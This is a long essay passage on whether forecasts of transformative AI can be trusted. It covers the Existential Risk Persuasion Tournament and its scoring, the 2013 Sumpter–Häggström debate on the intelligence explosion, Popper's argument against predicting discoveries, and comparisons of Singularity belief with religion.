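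Another of the five was Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made many predictions for 2009. Volunteers rated about 40% of them true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider surprisingly good for such specific claims. Kurzweil himself counted 86% of his predictions for that year as correct, so forecasters should probably not grade their own predictions. Volunteers later rated about a quarter of the book's predictions for 2019 true or weakly true. Doubling the horizon seems to have cut the success rate by nearly half, though this evidence comes from one forecaster, who chose what to predict.

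In 2019, Muehlhauser reviewed studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead to learn whether such forecasting is feasible. He concluded that he could not learn much from the studies. Forecasters had often written too vaguely for anyone to judge their accuracy, and they rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration. Researchers also seldom compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing would change. Without a baseline, a 70% success rate could come from insight or from easy questions.

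The studies that do report success rates suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the subject. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked a panel of experts to judge the list, and they accepted fewer than half of the forecasts as correct and on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. In 2018 two US Army researchers, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, found a similar difference when they compared forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of around 2020 with open sources on what armed forces actually had. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, and clearly higher for gathering and processing information than for weapons and other physical equipment.

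Both results are somewhat encouraging for people who forecast AI, but scoring a list of predictions shows only whether the predicted things happened. A list can be 80% correct and still omit the most important development of the period. Military forecasts may also be unusually easy, since weapons take decades to develop and an expert writing in 1995 could describe projects that governments had already started to fund.

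The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided some of these problems by using forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997. Experts had estimated the chance that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and three colleagues scored the answers once the 25 years were over. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even in the shorter forecasts. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders. This is rare evidence that people can know something useful about the world decades ahead. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, so the results may not apply to a technology that would change the world quickly.

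### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock also helped design the most ambitious attempt to collect long-range forecasts that people can score properly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, his proposal with Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov, called for a new generation of forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022.

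The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, and 80 were experts, including 32 on AI, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-term risks in general. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers paid for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

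They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives each group's median estimate of the total risk, and Rose Hadshar summarises the estimates for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
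| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts' figure for extinction was eight times as high, and least about nuclear war.

Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. When asked in a survey after the tournament to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises showed the same pattern.

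The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, while a fifth of the superforecasters did. The 3% estimate therefore comes from AI specialists who were willing to spend months debating human extinction, and other specialists may think differently.

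Four months of argument changed very few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians, who should treat other well-informed people's considered opinions as evidence. They find it less puzzling if people look for support for their existing beliefs, and do so more freely when no outcome will show they were wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

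Participants had more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he says that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released, but when the institute asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, most did not change their forecasts.

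### Paying people for answers that nobody can check

Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts made in 2022, they used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. This method rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. If careful people tend to move towards the truth, an accurate prediction of their answers should be close to the best forecast of the outcome. There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' answers also make accurate short-range forecasts.

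The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a median probability of 0.088% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the best-scoring fifth gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group. If reciprocal scores measure good judgement, these figures are a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk.

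However, there were only five AI experts in that top fifth, and the method has a more basic problem. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may score well because they know each other's views, even when those views share a mistake.

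### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions covered language models' performance on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). A fourth covered when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

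| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

An observer deciding which group to trust about AI can apply Bayes' theorem to these probabilities. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who began with even odds between the two groups would end up 98% confident that the experts had the more accurate view.

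But the four results are not independent. They all depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so a forecaster who was wrong about that was bound to be wrong about all of them. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and each result has a 60% chance if it is fast and a 3% chance if it is slow. Superforecasters who thought fast progress 12% likely would then give each result about 10%, and experts who thought it 38% likely would give each about 25%. These figures are close to the two groups' actual averages over the four questions, 9.7% and 24.6%.

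In this model the chance of seeing all four results is

superforecasters: 0.12 × 0.6⁴ = 1.6%

experts: 0.38 × 0.6⁴ = 4.9%

with a negligible addition from the slow case. The likelihood ratio is just over 3, instead of 65. An observer who started at even odds should move to about 76%. The real correlation is surely less than perfect, so the right figure may be somewhat higher, but it should be much nearer to 3 than to 65, because the four results amount to little more than one surprise.

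The experts also look better when only the AI questions are counted. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

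On all six of these questions, the experts expected technology to advance further than the superforecasters did. The experts were therefore more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. These results may reflect a general difference in how much change each group expects, rather than any special insight the AI experts had into AI. Still, the superforecasters' misses on AI were large. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but OpenAI had spent $63 million on GPT-4 by early 2023, according to a leak that Astral Codex Ten cites.

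### Does short-range skill carry over?

Superforecasters, whom people often cite on AI risk because of their proven record, earned that record mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within two years. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That eight-month advantage is large, but most forecasts of transformative technology look decades ahead.

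The Forecasting Research Institute has so far found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions and their estimates of each long-term risk. Neither the worried nor the sceptical participants can therefore claim that the more accurate forecasters share their views.

This is weak evidence that short-range skill is irrelevant, since the test could easily have missed a real connection. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and luck in the accuracy scores moves the measured correlation towards zero. If a perfect measure of skill had a correlation of 0.3 with people's views on risk, but luck produced three-quarters of the variation in their scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.15. The participants were also similar in skill, which makes a connection harder to detect.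 Most did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy was about the same as that of the worst 3% in the tournament.

A more serious problem is that the short-term questions may reward forecasters for expecting things to go on as before. Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual superforecasters and experts. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. A forecaster who always expects continuity will score well on such questions, but she will also give a very low probability to any transformative technology, whether or not one is coming. Her record would look excellent until the first big break in the trend, which is what people want her to forecast.

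The median of people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat extending the past trend. This gives some support to the trend models that Cotra, METR and others use, at least over two or three years.

Short-range results also can't show which of two people is right about the long run if both made the same short-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI had typical expectations for the next few years. When both sides give an outcome the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the outcome doesn't favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for questions resolving by 2030 on which they would differ and whose answers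 would most change their minds. The groups' median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 were 20% and 0.12% respectively. On average, the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow this roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that outcome will barely favour the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% over the experts' 3%, with a likelihood ratio of 99.62 ÷ 97, or about 1.03. Questions about when the technology will arrive are more informative. One, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If it happens, the ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if it does not, the ratio will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

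### AI systems as forecasters

During 2026, AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that no AI had won before. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots and found the humans ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The humans had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

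Some forecasters dispute the claim that AI has matched superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and it has to adjust scores statistically because people and machines answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a fundamental flaw and says that in its own client work, admittedly a small sample, AI has not equalled its superforecasters. *The copier line* adds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human and machine, scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they were shown.

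Whoever is right, the questions cover short horizons. Typical questions in Metaculus's spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. People already use the same systems for much longer forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) tried one on a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and it gave him a 7% probability for an outcome in 2040. Nobody knows whether its 7% forecasts for fourteen years ahead come true 7% of the time.

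AI could in principle provide the long-range forecasting record that people lack. A model trained only on text written before 2000 could make thousands of forecasts for 2020, and researchers could score them the same day. But later knowledge is hard to keep out. In a review of AI forecasting, Metaculus warns that search tools let recent articles through and that models do a poor job of ignoring later events covered in their training data. A fair test would need a model trained without any later text, and there may be too little writing available from before 2000 to train a good forecaster.

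## Can a claim about the far future be scientific before it can be tested?

A forecaster with no long-range record can still give reasons for a forecast. In October 2013, two mathematicians in Sweden argued publicly about whether reasons are enough. Olle Häggström, a professor in Gothenburg, often wrote about the intelligence explosion on his blog, and some readers complained that he gave crazy futurist scenarios too much credit. He invited David Sumpter of Uppsala University to make the sceptical case. *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (Sumpter, 2013) responds mainly to a short book by Luke Muehlhauser and some articles by Nick Bostrom.

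### The chariot

By "nonsense" Sumpter meant that no observations supported what he had read, though he found nothing logically wrong with it. He asks the reader to imagine living in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago, seeing a wheeled chariot for the first time and dreaming about what might follow. Some magical power might one day replace the horses. Tracks might cover the planet, and chariots might fly and drop bombs on the next town, with one bomb destroying a whole city. The neighbours say this is nonsense and there is a harvest to bring in, so the dreamer advances science by building a four-wheeled waggon to carry the crops.

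The dreamer was right about the future, but Sumpter thinks the neighbours were right too. He calls the flying bomb machines model M1 and the waggon model M2. By Bayes' theorem, P(M2 | data) is far greater than P(M1 | data), because one passing chariot provides almost no evidence about aircraft. He writes that M1 eventually coming true is irrelevant, since the question is whether the chariot was enough evidence for it.

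He says scientists make a model, test its predictions against data, revise it and repeat the process. He thinks writers on the intelligence explosion only make the model. He would rather see people work on more capable phones, a person-sized robot that can walk for two minutes in a small gust of wind, climate predictions some years ahead, and models of short-term economic change. He notes with some satisfaction that scientists and engineers were already working on all of these.

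The comparison between M1 and M2 proves less than it seems to. The waggon and bomber predictions can both come true, so a high probability for one doesn't make the other less likely. M1 is improbable largely because it is so detailed. If each of its five developments (horseless vehicles, worldwide tracks, flight, bombs, a bomb that destroys cities) had a 30% chance given the ones before, the full story would have a probability of about 0.2%. Horseless vehicles alone would still have a 30% chance, so the neighbours would have been wrong to call that part nonsense.

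### Climate in 2100

Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He said he was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion was likely and wanted only to show that Sumpter's argument failed. He read Sumpter as claiming both that the likelihood of an explosion isn't a scientific topic and that an explosion is very unlikely. If the first claim is true, he pointed out, the second is unscientific.

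He answered the first claim by comparing the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion is likely around 2100 with climate projections for that year. Nobody can directly test those projections today either, but climate scientists deduce them from things they can observe and test, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the way water vapour amplifies warming. Science includes deduction, so no serious person calls the projections unscientific. He gave another example in a footnote. Nobody has tested whether a newborn baby would survive half an hour submerged in fuming nitric acid, but we know from chemistry and physiology that it would die.

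A claim can be extremely well supported without a direct test. Whether the intelligence explosion is such a claim depends on what it is deduced from. Häggström listed the growth of computing power, the fact that nature has produced intelligence at least once, and research on human biases. He conceded that climate science was incomparably better developed.

Good's intelligence explosion, like a climate projection, depends on the strength of a feedback loop. Climate scientists can measure how much extra water vapour warmer air holds and how much heat the vapour traps. In 2013 nobody had a comparable measurement for self-improving AI, so Häggström's evidence supported calling an intelligence explosion "possible" but not "likely around 2100". People have since begun to measure the strength of this feedback. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's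 progress. When a surprising measurement forces forecasters to revise a model, they are testing it against data as Sumpter asked.

Masrani rejects the climate analogy altogether in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*. The paper argues that climate projections use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts use trends, which eventually stop. For example, a child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

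This is a real difference, but physical laws can't predict the climate of 2100 on their own. The temperature will also depend on how much fuel people burn and what they invent in the meantime, as Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute pointed out in the exchange Masrani was answering. Climate scientists therefore make their projections conditional on a path for emissions. AI forecasters can likewise say what they expect if spending on computation keeps growing at a given rate. But while physics narrows the warming from a given path of emissions to a range, no comparably secure law relates the amount of computation to what the resulting machine will be able to do.

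### The half marathon

Häggström thought Sumpter's second claim rested on the bad inference that an intelligence explosion must be much less probable than a robot that stays on its feet because it is much harder to achieve. As a counterexample, he used the Gothenburg half marathon, which he had entered 16 times and always finished. For the next race, he put his chance of completing the first 500 metres at 0.995 and his chance of completing all 21 kilometres at 0.97. The two probabilities are close even though the full race is 42 times as long and many times harder.

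A commenter, Anders M., thought the example weak because the race is just the first 500 metres repeated 42 times. But if every 500 metres carried a separate 0.5% risk of failure, the chance of finishing would be 0.995^42, or 81%. Häggström's 97% is higher because the stretches aren't independent. A runner who is fit enough for the early ones is probably fit enough for the rest, much as a candidate who survives five stages of an election is more likely to survive the sixth.

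Anders M. preferred an example from spaceflight. Someone in 1919 could have argued that a trip to the moon was extremely improbable because the best rocket builder alive could barely make a rocket fly straight. People went to the moon fifty years later. Technology accumulates, so how hard something is today is a poor guide to whether anyone will have done it in half a century.

Sumpter replied in the comments under Häggström's post that he had never called an intelligence explosion unlikely; he had written that he didn't know. He argued that people have plenty of data about running and about walking robots, so they can build a model, check it and trust it a little beyond the cases they checked. This is a good reply, because Häggström's 0.97 comes from a record. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 16 finishes out of 16, gives a similar 17/18, or 94%. The example shows that "much harder"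 doesn't imply "much less probable", but it doesn't help estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion.

### How much theory can the data carry?

By this stage the two men agreed on more than their titles suggest. Neither had a probability to offer, and both thought the evidence was thin, but they disagreed about what to do with it.

Sumpter couldn't see whether to start building a model from developments in bio-engineering, from Moore's law, or from programs that play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Each model would have many parameters that he couldn't estimate, and he would end up with a large number of plausible models, only some of which would predict an intelligence explosion. He later added that the probability of a model tends to fall exponentially as data become scarcer.

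A tiny probability is roughly right for a single detailed model of the future of AI. If ten yes-or-no questions are open, there are 1,024 combinations of answers, and with no evidence to favour any of them, each gets about 0.1%. But an intelligence explosion is a result that many of these combinations may share. If 300 of them lead to it, its probability is 29%, even if we have no hope of picking the correct model. The 29% isn't a serious estimate, because somebody else could choose different questions and get a different count. The example still shows that Sumpter's description of his own ignorance doesn't imply a tiny probability for an intelligence explosion.

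Sumpter was more convincing when he complained that papers on the intelligence explosion discuss too little data for the amount of theory they contain. Häggström asked whether he wanted data that inform a theory of the intelligence explosion or data that demonstrate one is coming. Sumpter wanted the first kind, and much more of it. Charles Darwin sailed round the world for five years and talked to farmers about breeding before he sketched a tree of life. Sumpter invited readers to compare how much of *On the Origin of Species* is careful discussion of data with how much of an intelligence-explosion paper is. Neurobiology and research on learning algorithms had produced vast quantities of relevant data that raised many small unanswered questions, and he thought the scientific work was to answer them.

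Häggström suggested that they might accept different proportions of deduction to observation. He would accept more deduction when a question was this important and he saw no other way to make progress. He also noted that climate research received at least a thousand times as much funding, and thought it sensible to spend a little on other threats. Another commenter, AlphaCeph, gave the best version of this defence, arguing that scientists avoid grand theorising because they can usually wait for the details and correct their mistakes, but that they might not get to correct a first mistake with a machine more intelligent than people.

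That is a reason to study the question, but it doesn't affect whether any particular answer is correct. Theorists working on an important subject with few data can be wrong for a long time without finding out. It seems reasonable to let Häggström do his research and to hold his conclusions to Sumpter's standard, which would mean keeping probabilities well away from 0 and 1 and revising them readily when measurements arrive.

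### Who has to prove what?

Near the end of the exchange, Sumpter said that it was up to Häggström to produce the data, since it is hard to give evidence for something missing. Häggström (2017) returned to this after two Gothenburg colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, had attacked his views at a seminar. He set out two hypotheses. H1 is that superintelligence is too hard for human technology to achieve by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck. H2 is that it is within reach by then if progress continues.

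Häggström's colleagues, as he describes them, treated H1 like the claim that all swans are white, which a single black swan would refute. On this view, we may accept H1 until somebody builds a superintelligent machine. Häggström replied that an opponent could make the same argument for H2. If H2 is false, there must be some obstacle, perhaps a theorem that no search method can find a superintelligent design in a reasonable time, and we may accept H2 until somebody demonstrates that obstacle. Häggström defends neither position and thinks both sides should give reasons for their claims.

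Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the fear that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström pointed out that physicists had answered that fear with detailed arguments for why the probability is small. He knew of no paper that did the same for AI, only of people who had a hunch that the risk was small.

But sharing the burden of proof doesn't require starting at 50%. Anyone who gave even odds to superintelligence by 2100 and, for the same reason, by 2050 would be assigning zero probability to its first arriving between those years. After both sides have given their reasons, they still have to choose a reference class, which is Davidson's problem.

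### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument that, if it works, settles the question without any data. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which Masrani quotes at length, Popper reasons that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that we can't predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational methods, and that we therefore can't predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Popper supports by reasoning that if knowledge really grows, we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. He also offered a formal proof, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

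The usual example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* that Malthus relied on the science of his day and couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food. The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, gave another example in an interview with Joe Walker (*Against Bayesianism*). Somebody forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody could have predicted that it would produce useful energy without first discovering that it could.

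Popper drew a narrower conclusion than some of his admirers do. He allowed conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", and thought economists could make them. He also accepted that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, because the solar system, unlike human history, is isolated and repeats itself.

The argument is compatible with estimating the probability that a discovery will occur. For example, Davidson found that mathematicians had solved about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures per year of research. Somebody watching 170 of them could have expected about one solution in the next year, and put the chance of at least one at 63%, without knowing which conjecture would be solved or how. This forecasts the growth of knowledge without requiring the new knowledge itself. The forecast could still fail if somebody found a much better way of doing mathematics,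 so the forecaster should make the range wider to allow for that.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* goes further and argues that Popper's crucial premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what we don't know yet, then we don't know it yet, but it doesn't follow that we can't predict anything about what people will come to accept. The article also mentions people who foresaw television early in the twentieth century with no idea how to build a set. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits Francis Bacon with accurately predicting the growth of modern science in the early 1600s, when hardly any of its content existed.

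How much a forecaster must know about a future technology depends on how much of its design is included in the description. In a footnote, Häggström quotes the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that a Stone Age thinker who could prophesy the wheel would already know what a wheel looks like, and so would be on the way to building one. A description of a wheel is nearly a design for one. "A machine that can do any research a person can" describes what the machine does but not how it works, so a person can put a probability on it without being able to build it.

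Deutsch rejects even this. According to notes by Zender, he holds that no good explanation can predict "the probability of an outcome" if new knowledge will significantly affect that outcome. He told Walker that he accepts a calculated probability that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, because the number comes from a good explanation. But he rejects Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

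The nuclear example supports part of Deutsch's objection. Nuclear power never occurred to people in 1900, so they had no view of how probable it was. Anyone who listed the possible energy sources of 1960 and made the probabilities add up to 100% would have been wrong, however carefully they worked. The remedy is to reserve some probability for "something not on this list" and to base the amount on how often earlier lists left out what mattered. The resulting estimate is rough, but the objection then concerns its accuracy, which logic alone can't settle.

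Deutsch also finds his rule hard to keep. In the same interview with Walker, he praises a book that forecast that the Soviet Union would collapse around 1984, because its author explained why the system couldn't survive. The collapse came in 1991, and what Soviet citizens and leaders learned before then surely affected the outcome, yet Deutsch counts the forecast as a legitimate prediction. If a good explanation is enough to make that forecast legitimate, the dispute over AI is about whether anybody has a good explanation.

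In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour*, Masrani defends Popper but accepts predictions of specific events, under specific conditions, within a stated time. He objects to predicting a "singularity" with no date. By that standard, a forecast that AI will replace a company's human research staff by the end of 2027 unless developers slow down is acceptable, whether or not it is true. Elsewhere he calls the prediction of AGI within fifty years completely nonsensical, but that prediction has a deadline, and a forecaster could add the conditions and a test.

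Popper's argument has more force against forecasts of what happens after an invention. Deutsch then supposes that somebody in 1900 learned by magic that nuclear power was coming. That person might have predicted that fossil fuels would fade by mid-century and the climate would stay as it was, but wouldn't have foreseen an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power. Similarly, a forecaster who is fairly good at predicting whether machines will match human researchers by 2060 could be almost useless at predicting what the world will be like in 2080.

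### Looking back from 2026

Engineers have since done most of what Sumpter thought worth trying. Phones answer spoken questions and carry out errands. In April 2025 a humanoid robot finished a half marathon in Beijing in about two hours and forty minutes, with a few battery changes, accomplishing both Häggström's hard task and Sumpter's modest one. Global temperatures have kept rising broadly as climate models projected. Short-term economic forecasts have done worst, and few forecasters predicted the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

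AI has won Olympiad gold and completed day-long software tasks, both far beyond anything on the list, and people now disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are "like, in the singularity", and Riemer and Peter of the University of Sydney wrote an article arguing that he was wrong.

Later events don't show that Häggström won his 2013 argument with Sumpter. Neither man stated a probability for an intelligence explosion, so neither can be scored. Sumpter had also rightly said beforehand that a forecast coming true doesn't show that the forecaster had grounds for it. If a thousand Mesopotamians had each imagined a different future for the chariot, one of them might well have hit on flying bombs, and anyone who heard only that story would mistake a lucky guess for foresight. Similarly, if AI had stalled in 2014, that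 would not have shown that it was foolish, on the evidence of 2013, to think rapid progress possible.

One can check the reasons for a claim about the future against what people knew at the time. In the comments, Sumpter said that modern computer science was in many ways in crisis over its lack of progress, and advised doubters to visit a machine learning conference. A year earlier, the neural network AlexNet had won the main image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. So his picture of the field was already out of date, and he could have known this at the time. But one contest in labelling photographs was weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, and his wider caution still stands.

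The same check gives mixed results for Häggström's evidence. He was right that growth in computing power mattered. But no one could have used Moore's law to predict how much developers would spend or how fast algorithms would improve, and those accounted for much of the progress. He has since changed his mind. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, a lecture in Lund, Häggström (2025) called the handling of AI the largest and most urgent question facing humanity. Twelve years of new evidence can justify that change without implying that his agnosticism in 2013 was a mistake.

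Jules Verne offers a neater example of reasoning that can be judged apart from its result. In *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, published around 1870, when nobody knew whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen sea, he argued for land. As Deutsch retold the argument to Walker, icebergs come only from glaciers, glaciers form only on land, and the far south has many more icebergs than the far north. A reader in 1870 could have asked a whaling captain about the icebergs and a geologist about the glaciers, and formed a fair opinion of the argument forty years before anyone reached the Pole.

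## When does belief in transformative technology resemble religion?

Sumpter called the intelligence explosion nonsense because he found too little in it that could be checked, whereas Verne's readers could ask a whaling captain about his icebergs. Other critics go further and call belief in the intelligence explosion a religion. They can mean that its content resembles religion, since the predicted future often includes immortality, a day of reckoning or a godlike mind. They can also mean that people believe in it without adequate grounds, or that believers behave like a sect, following prophets and explaining away failed dates. These faults can occur separately. An astronomer who has measured an asteroid's orbit may correctly predict the end of the world, and an investor may believe in a slightly better battery only because a charming founder promised it.

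### Heaven in software

In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares the content of these beliefs with that of religion in detail. She calls the outlook of Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler "techno-supernaturalism". They expect people to copy their minds into computers and live for as long as the data survive. Moravec and Tipler also expect future machines to resurrect the dead by working out what past humans were like and simulating them. Kurzweil predicts that intelligence will spread through the matter of the universe until it "wakes up", which he says is about as close to God as he can imagine.

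Some of the parallels are very close. In the eleventh century, St Anselm wrote that the light in which God dwells was too bright for him to look at directly. Kurzweil says that the Singularity, like the sun, is best squinted at from the corner of one's eye. The medieval rabbi Maimonides taught that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the life to come. In "Letter from Utopia", Nick Bostrom describes a happiness so far beyond human feelings that our words can't express it. Proudfoot objects that a promise nobody can understand has very little content.

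Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks the likeness is inherited from religion. Geraci and Robinson trace the structure of Moravec's and Kurzweil's claims to Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci adds that people in Japan commonly approach robots and AI differently. Computers work the same way in Japan as elsewhere, so if expectations about them vary with a country's religious history, something other than the evidence is shaping those expectations.

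Proudfoot's best argument is about Kurzweil's theory of survival, which holds that a person is a pattern of information, so anything with the same pattern is the same person. If engineers scanned Dora's brain as she died and started two copies, then on this theory both would be Dora, and therefore the same person as each other, even if one lived in a robot and the other in a simulation. Kurzweil concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him. This contradicts his theory, but he keeps the theory anyway. Proudfoot compares this to faith, which Voltaire defined as believing what seems false to our understanding.

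Francis Heylighen, who replies to her in the same book, agrees about the religious parallels but calls the argument about copies nitpicking. He says personal identity is vague in ordinary life too, since he has little in common with himself as a baby. He thinks continuity makes him the same person, and a copy started decades after his death would lack it. He could accept a kind of immortality in which machines gradually replaced the parts of his body.

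Hardly any of this affects the forecasts that governments and foundations use. AI could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI without anyone living forever. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, and that date would stand even if he gave up hope of an afterlife. Proudfoot suggests that the Singularity appeals to people because it relieves their fear of death, but she notes that this doesn't make the Singularity hypothesis false.

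### A law of the universe

Religious content becomes a problem for a forecast when it replaces evidence. Fisher and Severini find this in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the claim that as old technologies level off, new ones arrive to continue the growth. Kurzweil extends the law back to the Big Bang and plots the first chemical structures, life, brains and human technology on one accelerating curve, which reaches the Singularity in the mid-2040s. He calls the Singularity our "destiny" and the growth of order the "purpose" of technological change.

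Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think that AI will inevitably transform society from people who think it probably will. Vernor Vinge belonged to the first group in 1983, when he wrote that we could be more certain of the Singularity than of the process leading to it, which he called "not important". In 2009, Bostrom took the more modest position that a posthuman future was likely, but only if current trends continued and superintelligence turned out to be possible.

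In Bayesian terms, calling something inevitable means giving it a probability of 1, which no evidence can lower. If the growth of computing stopped tomorrow, a person who thought the Singularity was the destiny of the universe could say that the next technology hadn't arrived yet. But Bostrom would have to lower his estimate, because one of his two conditions would have failed.

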